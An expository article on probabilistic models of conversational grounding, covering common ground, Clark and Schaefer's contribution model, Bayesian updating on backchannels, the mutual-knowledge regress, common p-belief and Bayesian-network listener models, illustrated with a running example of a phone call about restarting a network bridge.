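# Probabilistic Models of Grounding in Dialogue: How Speakers and Listeners Estimate What They Share

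## Common ground, grounding and the use of probability

In the study of conversation, grounding is the joint process by which people establish that they have understood what one of them said. (In artificial intelligence, the word also refers to the link between symbols and things in the world, which is a separate subject.) People can't observe a partner's knowledge directly, so each has to estimate what the other knows and has understood. Philosophers and psychologists developed the basic account between the late 1960s and the early 1990s, almost entirely without numbers. Since the late 1990s, some computer scientists and cognitive scientists have treated the estimate as a probability that changes during the conversation.

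Suppose Ana is helping Ben set up a home network over the phone. Ben has three boxes on his desk: a modem, a router and a bridge, which joins two parts of the network. Ana says "restart the bridge", and Ben says "uh-huh". She does not know whether he knows which box that is, and she cannot see which one he reaches for. If he does know, explaining it would waste a few seconds and perhaps annoy him, but if he doesn't, he may unplug the router and cause a second fault.

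### Common ground

Common ground is what the participants in a conversation take to be shared, and take each other to regard as shared. The second condition distinguishes it from knowledge that two people merely happen to have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men now know, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to them jointly, her visit is common ground. Similarly, suppose Ben read the word "bridge" on the underside of the box yesterday. He and Ana both know which box it is, but Ana has no sign that he knows, so she is no better placed to decide how to phrase her instruction.

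Paul Grice brought the term "common ground" into the field in lectures in 1967. In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Stalnaker (2002) defined a proposition as common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes that, and so on. Philosophers dispute whether this series can be infinite. Stalnaker wrote "accepts" rather than "believes" because people often let a falsehood stand when it does no harm. For example, a guest at a party mentions "the man drinking a martini", and her listener, who knows that the glass holds mineral water, doesn't correct her because the phrase has already identified the right man.

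On this account, a speaker presupposes what she believes the common ground to be, and she can be wrong. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the participants presuppose different things. Some defects are easy to fix. If Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "How old is he?", Bob can answer that she is ten months old. But if Alice gestures loosely towards several women and says that "she" is a senator, Bob can tell that Alice thinks one of them is the obvious one, but not which. Ben may be in the same position. He can infer from "the bridge" that Ana thinks he knows the box, but that does not help him find it.

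Ana does have some basis for guessing what Ben knows. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes communal common ground, which people can assume because they belong to the same profession, city or language community, from personal common ground, which comes from things they have done or talked about together. If Ben is a network engineer, Ana can assume he knows what a bridge is. If they installed this one together last spring, she can assume he knows which box is the bridge. If he is a new neighbour who bought everything yesterday, she can assume very little.

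### Contributions

Most discourse theorists of the 1970s and 1980s would have counted Ana's instruction as common ground once she had uttered it, or at least if Ben had not objected. In *Contributing to Discourse*, the psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued that both idealisations leave out much of what people do when they talk. People look for positive evidence that the other person has understood, not just the absence of an objection.

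In Clark and Schaefer's model, the unit of conversation is the contribution, which two people make together in two phases. In the presentation phase, A presents an utterance to B, assuming that if B gives evidence of at least a certain strength, A can believe that B understands it. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that he believes he understands, assuming that once A notices it, A will also believe that B understands. The contribution is complete only when both phases are.

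One of their examples comes from the London-Lund corpus, a large collection of secretly recorded British conversations. A man asks "how much does Norman get off", meaning time off work. His partner says "pardon", the man repeats the question, and the partner says "oh, only Friday and Monday". By saying "oh", the partner claims to have understood. The answer supports that claim, since a reply of "about six hundred pounds a month" would have exposed a misunderstanding. The questioner could still have objected, so the two can treat the question as successfully asked only once he lets the answer stand.

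The other person also has to hear and understand an acceptance, so each acceptance seems to need another, without end. Clark and Schaefer answer that people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before. In a librarian's exchange, for example, one speaker gives a book number, "F six two". The other repeats it in full, the first says "yes", and the second moves on to "thanks very much". The computer scientist Traum objects in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* that the required evidence must at some point shrink to nothing, and the model gives no way to tell "very little" from "none".

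### Evidence of understanding

Clark and Schaefer sorted the positive evidence a listener can give into five types and ranked them "roughly from weakest to strongest". The right-hand column gives examples of what Ben might do after "restart the bridge".

| Type of evidence | What the listener does | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps attending, with no sign of trouble | Stays on the line and sounds unworried |
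| Relevant next contribution | Starts on whatever would properly come next | "Do I wait for the light before I log in?" |
| Acknowledgement | Nods, or says "yeah" or "uh-huh" | "Uh-huh" |
| Demonstration | Shows what he took the speaker to mean | "So I unplug the flat one by the window" |
| Display | Repeats some or all of the speaker's words exactly | "Restart the bridge" |

The bridge example casts doubt on the top of this ranking. Ben can repeat "restart the bridge" perfectly without any idea what a bridge is, but if he says "the flat one by the window", Ana can tell which box he has in mind. Traum argues more generally that a demonstration is usually better evidence than a display, since a display may show only that the listener heard the words. He also doubts that a next turn is always strong evidence, because its value depends on whether it would have made sense without the earlier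 utterance. A short answer to a question is very strong evidence because it would be incoherent without the question. If Ben remarks that his printer has stopped too, Ana learns little about whether he understood "bridge", since he could have said that anyway.

How well the ranking fits seems to depend on the content. When somebody reads out a telephone number, the exact digits matter, so the speaker wants them repeated. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. People use other techniques to identify objects. An expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump says "take the spout", adds that it is the little one that looks like the end of an oil can, and waits for an "okay" before saying where to put it. Ana could do the same by asking "The bridge, the flat one?" and then pausing.

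The medium also affects what evidence people have. On the telephone they can hear each other without delay and speak at the same time, but they cannot see each other or share surroundings, so Ben cannot point at a box and Ana cannot see him frown. People seem to make up for some of the lost evidence in speech. In the London-Lund recordings, they followed an answer with "m" or something similar 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the phone, according to counts by Stenström that Clark and Schaefer cite. On the phone, Ana therefore has to rely more on sounds like "uh-huh" than she would in person.

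### How much is enough

People stop collecting evidence of understanding before all doubt is gone, once they reach what Clark and his colleagues call the grounding criterion. Clark and Brennan write that the speaker and the listeners have reached it when they mutually believe that the listeners "have understood what the contributor meant to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

The criterion depends heavily on "current purposes". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had already stated it in nearly the same words, and they give the example of a man telling a woman where he lives. She sets the criterion high if she wants to find his house, but a vague idea will do if they are breaking the ice at a party. Two people can also set it differently in the same conversation. A father teaching his five-year-old a game may keep checking long after the boy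 is sure he understands. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also proposed that people try to minimise the work that both of them do between starting a contribution and accepting it, so every extra check has to be worth the effort. Restarting a box is a small matter, but if Ana were about to have Ben wipe the bridge's settings, she would presumably want more than an "uh-huh".

### Why put numbers on it

The classical account already has most of what a probabilistic one needs. Clark and Brennan say that understanding can never be perfect. Traum cites a stronger result by Halpern and Moses, who proved that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief between parties whose messages may be lost. So a model that treats an utterance as either understood or not must at some point record a guess as a fact. Traum's own model did this, with only two degrees, grounded and ungrounded. He called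 that "clearly an oversimplification" but kept it because nobody had a good account of the degrees in between. Degrees of grounding are still an advanced topic in *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding* (2026), an ESSLLI summer-school course for doctoral students that begins with Clark.

The classical vocabulary also describes evidence as stronger or weaker and understanding as sufficient or insufficient, but it has no common scale for them. Ana can use a ranking of evidence to see that a demonstration is stronger than an "uh-huh", but not to work out how much an "uh-huh" should change her confidence that Ben has understood, how to combine it with what she already knew about him, or whether the result meets the criterion. She should be much more confident after an "uh-huh" from a network engineer than after one from a nervous beginner. Probability gives her one scale for all of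 this. What she knew beforehand sets the starting probability, each piece of evidence raises or lowers it, and the criterion is the level it has to reach.

Paek and Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, took this step for a talking computer system. They observed that earlier researchers had done relatively little to put explicit probabilities on the ways a listener can fail to understand, from not attending at all to missing the speaker's purpose. Their prototype, the Bayesian Receptionist, handled the kinds of requests people bring to a front desk at Microsoft. It computed probabilities for what a visitor wanted and whether it had heard the visitor properly, and used them to choose whether to act, ask the visitor to repeat the request or check a guess. A year later Horvitz and Paek (2000), in *Grounding Criterion*, recast the criterion as a decision rule.

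### Bayes' rule and one "uh-huh"

The calculation behind such systems is Bayes' rule, a theorem about how a probability should change when evidence comes in. Let K be the hypothesis that Ben knows which box is the bridge. (K is a fact about Ben alone, which makes it simpler than common ground, since common ground also involves what he thinks Ana thinks.) Let e be the evidence, his "uh-huh". Then

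P(K | e) = P(e | K) × P(K) / [ P(e | K) × P(K) + P(e | not K) × P(not K) ]

P(K) is the prior, the probability Ana gives the hypothesis before she hears anything. P(e | K) is the likelihood, the probability that Ben would say "uh-huh" if he knew the box, and P(e | not K) is the probability that he would say it if he did not. P(K | e), on the left, is the posterior, the probability she gives the hypothesis after hearing him.

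As an invented example, suppose that Ana's prior that Ben knows the box is 0.5, and that Ben would say "uh-huh" with probability 0.8 if he knew it and 0.4 if he did not. In 100 such cases, we would expect Ben to know the box in 50 and say "uh-huh" in 40 of those. In the 50 where he does not know it, we would expect him to say "uh-huh" in 20. He therefore says "uh-huh" in 60 cases and knows the box in 40 of them, so Ana's posterior after hearing it is 40/60, or about 0.67.

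Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give reasons why a man who does not know the box might often say "uh-huh" anyway, as he does four times in ten here. A listener who queries a plain phrase such as "the bridge" implies that the speaker chose it badly, and if she chose it well, he risks showing his own ignorance. He also wants to avoid the extra turns, so he lets the phrase pass, sometimes pretending to understand it, and trusts that it will become clear later. If everyone who was lost said so at once, the 0.4 would be 0, and a single "uh-huh" would show Ana that he knew the box. Her estimate would stay at 0.5 if people said "uh-huh" equally often whether or not they were lost.

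She can use the same figures to work out what to conclude if Ben does not say "uh-huh". Forty Bens are left, and ten of them know the box, so her probability that he knows it drops to 0.25. This gives a numerical example of Clark and Schaefer's objection to the older view that silence means understanding. If a listener who understood would probably have made some sound, silence is evidence that he did not understand.

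The prior matters as much as the noise. If Ana had believed from the start that Ben was an engineer and set her prior at 0.9, the same "uh-huh" would have raised her estimate to about 0.95. If she had thought he was a complete beginner and started at 0.1, it would have raised her estimate only to 0.18, and it would be better for her to describe the box.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a set of possibilities with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p, in units called bits. It is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Ana's prior of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities, and Ben's "uh-huh" lowers the entropy only to about 0.92 bits.

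## What a probability of shared knowledge is about

After Ben says "uh-huh", Ana thinks there is a 0.67 probability that he knows which box is the bridge. This is not yet the probability that they have common ground. Models of "uncertain common ground" assign probabilities to at least five different things, and the same number means something different for each. The table assumes that the flat box by the window is the bridge and that a model outputs 0.8.

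| What the probability is about | What 0.8 means for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|
| The partner's knowledge | Ana thinks it 80% likely that Ben knows the flat box is the bridge |
| Mutual belief | Ana thinks it 80% likely that she and Ben mutually believe it |
| The world, where the distribution itself is the common ground | Ana and Ben jointly treat it as 80% likely that the flat box is the bridge |
| Which set of possible worlds is the common ground | Ana thinks it 80% likely that she and Ben have settled on the flat box |
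| Two private estimates | Ana's estimate that the fact is shared is 0.8, and Ben's may be 0.3 |

### Where the quantities come apart

Suppose that last week Ana and Ben both thought the square box was the bridge. Ben has since learned from the label under the flat box that the flat one is the bridge. His sister has told Ana this, but Ben does not know that she did. Ana can now be almost certain that Ben knows which box is the bridge. But Ben thinks Ana still has the boxes mixed up, so when she says "restart the bridge" he may well restart the square one. For Ana, the probability that Ben knows the flat box is the bridge is close to 1, but the probability that they mutually believe it is close to 0. The probability of mutual belief can never be higher than the probability that Ben believes the fact, because mutual belief requires Ben to believe it.

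Another approach starts from possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be. Stalnaker modelled common ground as the set of worlds that fit everything the participants have agreed on, so accepting an assertion removes worlds from the set. Some later models, such as Anderson's common ground distributions, give each world a weight. For example, Ana and Ben may have agreed that one box is faulty and jointly treat it as 60% likely to be the modem, 30% the router and 10% the bridge. The 60% is the probability that the modem is the faulty box, and both of them may be certain about what they share.

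The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nothing in a set of worlds marks it as common ground, since two people who merely happen to believe the same things would have the same set. The objection applies equally to weighted worlds. If Ana and Ben had each privately arrived at 60, 30 and 10, their distributions would match, but they would have no common ground about the fault. The modeller therefore has to stipulate that the distribution is shared.

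Other models, including one by Qing, Goodman and Lassiter, put the probability on which set of worlds is the common ground. Say Ana knows that the flat box is the bridge, but isn't sure that this is shared with Ben. She gives 0.7 to a common ground in which the flat box is definitely the bridge, and 0.3 to one in which it could be any of the three boxes. If she spreads the 0.3 evenly over the boxes and averages the two common grounds, the flat box gets 0.8 and the other two get 0.1 each. Two people who were both unsure about the boxes, and knew that they both were, could have the same distribution as their common ground, so averaging loses the difference between their situation and Ana's. They should turn the boxes over and read the labels, while Ana should ask Ben whether he knows which box is the bridge.

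Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, points out that only an omniscient being could say what is common ground between two people, and that the two people act on their own beliefs about it. In one example, he and his son look at a shell on the beach. Clark assumes they both take it for a snail shell, and his son assumes they both take it for a conch. They discover the difference only when Clark mentions "the snail shell" and his son asks "What snail shell?" Ana and Ben could differ in the same way about last spring. She remembers explaining the bridge to him and gives a probability of 0.9 that they share the explanation, but he was half listening and would say 0.3. A model with a single probability for the pair can't represent this disagreement. The Multiple Perspectives theory represents a person's own view and the partner's view separately.

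Clark also expected such beliefs to vary in strength with the evidence. Looking at the shell together is excellent evidence that both people know there is a shell, but poor evidence that both know it is six years old. He thought pieces of common ground range in likelihood from 0 to nearly 1, although he did not calculate any of these likelihoods.

### The regress

Mutual belief is the hardest of these quantities to assign a probability to because its definition requires endless levels of belief about the other person's beliefs. Clark and Marshall illustrate the problem in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* with stories about a cinema. Ann and Bob read in the early newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is on at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. If only Ann sees the correction, she can't sensibly ask Bob whether he has seen "the movie showing at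 the Roxy tonight", because he will think of the wrong film. In another version, Bob circles the correction in red and Ann finds his circle later. She now knows that he has seen the correction, but he has no way of knowing that she has, so if she asks the same question he will probably still think she means *A Day at the Races*.

In the last version, Bob sees Ann notice his red circle, and Ann sees in a mirror that he is watching her, but he doesn't realise that she has seen him. This is still not enough, because he may believe that she thinks he thinks she has missed the correction. For every condition that Clark and Marshall add, there is another scenario in which the condition is met but is not enough. If checking each condition takes a moment, Ann would need forever to choose a phrase, yet people choose such phrases within seconds. Clark and Marshall call this the mutual knowledge paradox.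 The number of conditions also grows with the number of people. By Clark's later count, two people need two statements at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third, while three people need 3, 9 and 27.

Talking for longer adds levels to the series but never completes it, because an infinite number always remain. In *An empirically based computational model of grounding in dialogue*, Bunt, Morante and Keizer follow an exchange in which one person says that the next train is at 11:02, the other repeats the time, the first confirms it and the other says thanks. After these four turns, the person who gave the time has beliefs nested up to five deep. He believes that the other believes that he believes that the other believes that he believes the train is at 11:02.

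The probability that a whole chain of beliefs about beliefs holds depends on whether the deeper steps add new doubts or repeat the same one. Suppose Ana is 0.9 confident of each step, given the steps before it: that Ben believes the flat box is the bridge, that he believes she believes it, and that he believes she believes he does. Her confidence in all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If every further step adds a new 10% doubt, her confidence falls to 0.35 after ten steps and continues towards zero, so nothing is ever common ground. But Clark and Marshall suggest that if the fourth condition holds, all the later ones very probably hold too. If Ana's confidence went 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the product would settle at about 0.89.

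A very long finite series does not always do as well as the infinite one, as Rubinstein's email game shows (Liang, 2022, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*). Two players each choose a safe action or a risky one. The risky action pays off only if conditions are right and both players choose it, and a player who takes the risk alone loses more than she could have gained. Only one player learns whether conditions are right. If they are, her computer emails the other player's, which sends back a confirmation. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email is lost. Each email has a small probability ε of being lost.

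A player whose last email got no answer knows that either it or the reply went missing. The probability that her email went missing is ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε), which is always above one half. If one email in ten goes missing, it is 0.53. If hers went missing, the other player has received one email fewer than if the reply had. The proof starts with a player who has received no emails and plays safe, then works up one email at a time. At each step, a player is more likely than not to face somebody who plays safe, so she plays safe too. In the only equilibrium in which the informed player plays safe under bad conditions, both players always play safe, even after a thousand confirmations. If it were common knowledge that conditions were good, both could take the risk.

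### One occasion instead of many beliefs

Clark and Marshall consider the easy reply that people use what they call truncation heuristics, checking only the first few conditions or only the fourth. Such checks would seldom mislead, since mirrors and secret watchers are rare, but they don't guarantee that the reference will succeed. Some philosophers accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bach and Harnish define mutual belief as stopping at the third level and leave the deeper ones to "spies or deceptive intimates".

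The philosopher David Lewis had found another way out in 1969. On his account, as Clark restates it, a fact is common ground in a group if there is some basis, such as a scene or an event, that meets three conditions:

1. Everyone in the group has information that the basis holds.
2. The basis indicates to everyone that everyone has this information.
3. The basis indicates the fact to everyone.

If Ana visits Ben, holds up the flat box and says "this is the bridge" while they both look at it, that scene is the basis for their shared knowledge that the box is the bridge. Each could infer that the other believes that they believe this, and so on to any depth, but they don't have to. Lewis described these levels as a chain of implications, not as steps in anyone's actual reasoning. Clark and Marshall's co-presence heuristics apply the idea to conversation. A speaker looks for an occasion when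 she, the listener and the object were present together, physically or in earlier talk, so Ana only has to remember the visit rather than check a list of beliefs.

For knowledge to be shared, the two people need the same basis for it. Clark imagines that he and his son both believe they mutually expect him home at six. Clark believes this because of a note that his son never read, and his son believes it because of a note that Clark never got. Their beliefs match, but neither has good grounds for thinking that the expectation is mutual.

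The shared basis avoids the infinite checking by relying heavily on the word "indicates". Ben may have been looking at the box while thinking about lunch, and the three conditions don't measure how likely that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that being entitled to infer each further level is not the same as believing it, so anyone who defines common ground as an infinite stack of actual beliefs will not find it in Lewis's scene. The reply works best for people willing to count what Ana and Ben could infer as well as what they have inferred.

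### Taking understanding for granted until something goes wrong

*Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* (Walker, 1996) made Lewis's schema computational by using the conversation itself as the basis. Walker called the result mutual supposition because people can withdraw it. A speaker assumes that the listener is attending, has heard the words, has understood their content, has drawn the intended inferences and accepts what was said. Each assumption starts as a hypothesis, the weakest of three grades, and can rise to default and then to linguistic. Any reply that doesn't signal trouble raises them all to default, and particular replies raise some of them to linguistic. An "uh-huh" does this only for attention, a repetition for attention and hearing, and a paraphrase for attention, hearing and understanding of the content. A conclusion gets the grade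 of the weakest assumption behind it.

Replies like these establish acceptance as a default at most. Before the listener replies, acceptance is only a hypothesis, which other inferences can defeat. In one of Walker's examples, one person says "There's a man in the garage" and another answers "There's something in the garage." The answer follows logically from the claim, but by saying less than he could have, the second speaker implies that it isn't a man. That implication is a default, so it overrides the hypothesis that he accepted the claim.

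Walker grades assumptions instead of giving them numerical probabilities, and a set of assumptions gets the grade of its weakest member. If Ana had five independent assumptions and was 0.9 sure of each, she should be only 0.59 sure of all five, but this weakest-link rule would give the set the same grade as each assumption alone. Walker's 43 acceptances and 31 rejections, drawn from radio advice programmes and earlier literature, show that speakers use these forms of reply, but not how confident the replies make anyone.

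Bunt and colleagues use weak beliefs, which a person can hold while still wanting to check them. Under normal conditions, a speaker weakly believes that her listener understands and believes her. Everybody makes this assumption and expects others to make it, so both people can take it as mutually believed, at every level, that the speaker weakly believes that the listener believes her. On this account, the infinite series of nested beliefs exists from the start, and the conversation only has to strengthen the one weak belief in it.

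Their rule for this, the Strengthening Principle, requires positive feedback twice, once on the original utterance and once on the response to that feedback. In the train example, the person who asked says "Okay thanks" and hears "You're welcome". It would then be very odd for him to add that he thought the train was at 11:08, though he could have said so instead of thanking. The paper gives this one contrast as evidence and refers to corpus studies by Morante for the rest.

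This explains why people stop after a few turns, but it assumes the infinite series of beliefs about each other's beliefs instead of deriving it from what was said. It also distinguishes only weak belief from firm belief, so the same two rounds would be enough for agreeing on a train time and for wiping the bridge's settings.

### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, kept the infinite series of levels that defines common knowledge but replaced knowledge at each level with a weaker condition, p-belief. A person p-believes an event if, given her information, she assigns it a probability of at least p. An event is common p-belief between two people if each p-believes it, each p-believes that they both do, and so on without end.

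They also gave an equivalent definition that does not require anybody to work through the levels one by one. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, both people p-believe that it has happened. E is common p-belief if some p-evident event F has happened, and both people p-believe E whenever F happens. If Bₚ(X) is the set of situations in which both people p-believe X, the two requirements on F are F ⊆ Bₚ(F) and F ⊆ Bₚ(E).

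Suppose Ana promises to text Ben the name of the right box at noon, and both know that one text in ten goes missing. Let E be the event that the text reaches him. When it does, Ben is certain of it, and Ana, who can't tell whether it arrived, gives E a probability of 0.9. E is therefore 0.9-evident, and it is common 0.9-belief whenever it happens. Ana is 0.9 sure that Ben has the text. Once Ben has the text, he is certain that she is 0.9 sure. She is 0.9 sure that he is certain of that. The only doubt at any level is whether the text got through, so the figure does not fall to 0.73 (0.9³) at the third level.

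Now suppose Ben's phone sends an automatic receipt, which also goes missing one time in ten. Both messages get through 81% of the time. Ana is then certain that Ben has the text, but Ben is only 0.9 sure that she has the receipt, so the common belief is still at 0.9. In another 9% of cases, the text arrives but the receipt does not, and Ana puts the probability that Ben has the text at only 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47. The receipt makes Ana better informed on average, but the pair now reach common 0.9-belief 81% of the time instead of 90%.

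Morris (1999) makes the general point in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* that more information can reduce the degree of common p-belief. He says people have weak common p-belief if they already have common p-belief or would have it if they ignored some of their information, as Ana could by not looking for receipts. In the example, 0.9 is how strongly both people believe at every level and 0.81 is the probability that they reach that state of belief, so "Common ground: 0.9" could refer to either kind of number.

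The wording of the series matters too. Morris gives an example with six equally likely situations and a threshold of 0.6. In one situation, every chain of the form "she believes that he believes that she believes" holds at 0.6, however long it is, but "both believe that both believe that both believe" fails. This is possible because a person can assign a probability of at least 0.6 to each of two claims without assigning 0.6 to both being true, and the chains never require her to combine them.

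Common p-belief does not require certainty, but according to *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020), people who have it behave in approximately the same way as people with common knowledge. This is not true of people whose beliefs about each other's beliefs stop at some high level. Common p-belief does rest on strong assumptions, though. In Liang's setup, people start from the same prior and know how each other's information depends on the situation. Ana and Ben had this kind of knowledge about texts, since both knew that one in ten goes missing. But Ana does not know how often Ben says "uh-huh" when he is lost, and Ben may have quite a different idea of it.

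### Probability and prominence

Worden (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Language*, gives each fact in the common ground a probability P that it is true and a prominence Q. Q is also between 0 and 1 and reflects how likely the speakers are to use the fact in interpreting what comes next. Ana and Ben could both be certain that the flat box is the bridge but not be thinking about it, so P would be 1 and Q perhaps 0.2.

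Speakers choose words according to prominence. In one of Worden's examples, Joe has a prominence of 1, Anna 0.8 and Fred 0.6. A listener would take "he" to mean Joe, the most prominent male, so a speaker who means Fred has to use his name. Similarly, if Ana and Ben have just been discussing the router, Ben would take "restart it" to mean the router.

Prominence also deals with the regress. Two rules allow the inference, from any fact in the common ground, that the speaker knows it and that the listener knows it. Both can apply to their own results, so they generate "she knows that he knows that she knows" without end. The inferences have a conditional probability of 1, so P does not fall from one level to the next, but Q does. Worden suggests, as one possibility, halving Q at each level. Starting from 1, Q would fall to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and then 0.0625. The search starts with the most prominent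 facts and stops at some cut-off, so with a cut-off of 0.1 it would consider only the first three levels.

This seems to be a truncation heuristic with a movable stopping point, and it would fail in the same rare cases. It also has little bearing on Ana's problem, because P is the probability that a fact is true, not that the two people share it. Worden assumes that both start with the same common ground, knowledge of the world and stock of language. Ben may not know what "bridge" means, and then that assumption is false from the start.

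Worden describes an online demonstration that produces, understands and learns a 40-word subset of English. It covers only the syntax and semantics of declarative language, not common ground, and it includes no conversation, so it does not test prominence. He also writes that the rule for setting the prominence of an inferred fact is not yet fully defined. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that AI systems will need an explicit and stable model of the common ground they share with their users, and that large language models have none.

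## How signs of understanding change the estimate

Ben's first "uh-huh" took Ana's estimate to 0.67. Each of his later replies in the call should change it again, with the posterior after one reply serving as the prior for the next.

The arithmetic is easier with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.67 is odds of 2 to 1. Each reply multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reply if Ben knows the box divided by its probability if he doesn't. For "uh-huh" the ratio is 0.8 / 0.4, or 2. A second "uh-huh" with the same likelihoods therefore doubles Ana's odds of 2 to 1, giving 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80.

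Suppose Ben instead asks "the grey one?", which he would do with probability 0.1 if he knew the box and 0.4 if he didn't. The ratio is 0.25, so the odds fall to 1 to 2 and the probability to 0.33. Ana would need to hear two more "uh-huh"s to get back to 0.67.

### When a second "uh-huh" is not new evidence

The step from 0.67 to 0.80 assumes that the second "uh-huh" is independent of the first, both among people who know the box and among people who don't. This is doubtful, because some people murmur out of politeness and many murmur on cue. *Backchannel behavior is idiosyncratic* (Blomsma, 2024) cites studies finding that listeners often make these sounds after the speaker has lowered her pitch for at least 110 milliseconds. Pauses and the ends of complete sentences also prompt them. If Ana's voice drops at the end of every instruction, Ben may say "uh-huh" each time whether or not he is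 following.

Suppose that after his first "uh-huh", Ben says the next one automatically nine times in ten, and his reply depends on what he knows only one time in ten. He then says it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if he knows the box, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 if he doesn't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.04, so Ana's estimate should rise from 0.67 to 0.68. If she raises it to 0.80, she is counting much the same evidence twice. Ten "uh-huh"s would make her 99.9% sure if she treated them as independent, but on these figures she should be only 74% sure.

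His silence is still just as informative. He is silent only when he isn't responding automatically, and the probability of silence is 0.02 if he knows the box and 0.06 if he doesn't. The ratio is still one third, so one missing "uh-huh" lowers Ana's estimate that he knows the box from 0.67 to 0.40.

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, a model has to include whatever makes Ben repeat himself, such as his manners or Ana's falling pitch. So it needs a way to record what depends on what.

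### Dynamic Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from "Ben knows the box" to "Ben says uh-huh" means that the second depends directly on the first. The table for the first variable contains Ana's prior of 0.5, and the table for the second contains the 0.8 and the 0.4. The arrow runs from cause to effect, and Bayes' rule lets Ana work back from the effect, which she can observe, to the cause, which is hidden. She could add a variable for Ben's politeness, with its own arrow to "uh-huh". If she leaves it out, she makes the independence assumption, even if she doesn't mean to, because the model assumes no direct dependence where there is no arrow.

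The network is dynamic if it has a copy for each turn and arrows from one copy to the next. Ben's knowledge of the box will probably stay the same for a few seconds, but whether he is following can change with every instruction. Suppose Ana is 0.67 sure that he followed "restart the bridge", and now tells him to wait for the green light. Suppose also that a person who followed the last instruction has a 0.9 probability of following the next, and a person who was lost has a 0.3 probability. Before Ben responds, Ana should be 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.3, or 0.70, sure that he is following. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 form a small transition model, the part of the network that describes how the hidden state changes between turns.

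If Ben then says "uh-huh", her estimate rises to 0.82, and if he says nothing, it falls to 0.44. If she had started again at 0.5, his silence would have lowered it to 0.25. The estimate stays higher because the link between turns carries over some of the earlier evidence that Ben was following. The same kind of link can connect sessions weeks apart.

### The attributed listener state

Paek and Horvitz had already used Bayesian networks in their receptionist. Buschmeier and Kopp sketched a network in *Unveiling the Information State with a Bayesian Model of the Listener* (2011) for an artificial speaker that has to interpret a listener's nods and murmurs. In *Co-constructing Grounded Symbols* (2013), they extended it to five hidden variables, taken from a theory of feedback by the linguist Jens Allwood and colleagues. They used it in Billie, an on-screen character that tells people about their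 calendar appointments. The right-hand column gives an example of what might go wrong at each level for Ben.

| Hidden variable | Question about the listener | What might be wrong with Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Is he there and willing to go on? | He has put the phone down to answer the door |
| Perception | Did he catch the words? | A lorry went past while Ana was speaking |
| Understanding | Did he grasp what they meant? | He doesn't know what a bridge is |
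| Acceptance | Will he go along with it? | He won't restart anything until his film has downloaded |
| Agreement | Does he think it is right? | He will restart the bridge, but he blames the router |

Each variable can be low, medium or high, and the network gives a probability to each value. The arrows run from contact to perception, from perception to understanding, and from understanding to both acceptance and agreement. Evidence about one level therefore affects the estimates for the others. If Ben understood, he almost certainly heard, and if he didn't hear, he is unlikely to have understood. A sixth variable, the grounding status of the utterance, depends on all five, though not equally. For example, it should stay low if the listener is in contact but has heard nothing.

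In Buschmeier and Kopp's *Adapting Language Production to Listener Feedback Behaviour*, the network's most important evidence is the level of the listener's signal. If the listener signals understanding, the estimates of contact, perception and especially understanding go up, but those of acceptance and agreement go down. This is because people usually signal the highest level they can, so a listener who shows only understanding has probably not accepted yet. The network also uses how certain the listener seems. A nod and a word together suggest more certainty than a nod alone, and a drawn-out "hmm" suggests that the listener is still thinking. A variable specific to calendars records whether a proposed appointment clashes with another of similar priority.

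The remaining variable is the difficulty of what the speaker said, which depends on its length and on how new and surprising it was. Difficulty matters most when the listener is silent. If the listener is silent after a simple utterance, the estimates of their perception and understanding are mostly medium or high, while after a complex one they are mostly medium or low. Ana's figures above don't account for difficulty.

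Gaze can also help a speaker judge whether a listener has understood. In an example from Buschmeier and Kopp (2012), the agent announces a lunch with the user's supervisor on Thursday, and the user signals that she understands. If she is looking at the wrong slot in the calendar, she has quite possibly misunderstood, even though she says the same words as when she is looking at the right one. Ana would likewise discount an "uh-huh" if she could see Ben's hand on the router.

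The 2013 article compares the network's output for two replies. After a signal of understanding, the user is very probably in good contact and has heard and understood moderately or well. The utterance counts as fairly well grounded, with a significant chance that it isn't. After a signal of non-understanding, the probabilities for understanding, acceptance, agreement and grounding shift towards medium and low, while those for contact and perception hardly change. Billie can use these estimates to choose a repair. Repeating the same words louder might help a user who didn't hear them, but not one who heard them well. In one scenario, Billie says that an appointment has "simply" moved to Thursday, meaning that the time has stayed the same. The user looks puzzled and says "mmhm", the estimate of understanding drops to between medium and low, and Billie adds "at the same time".

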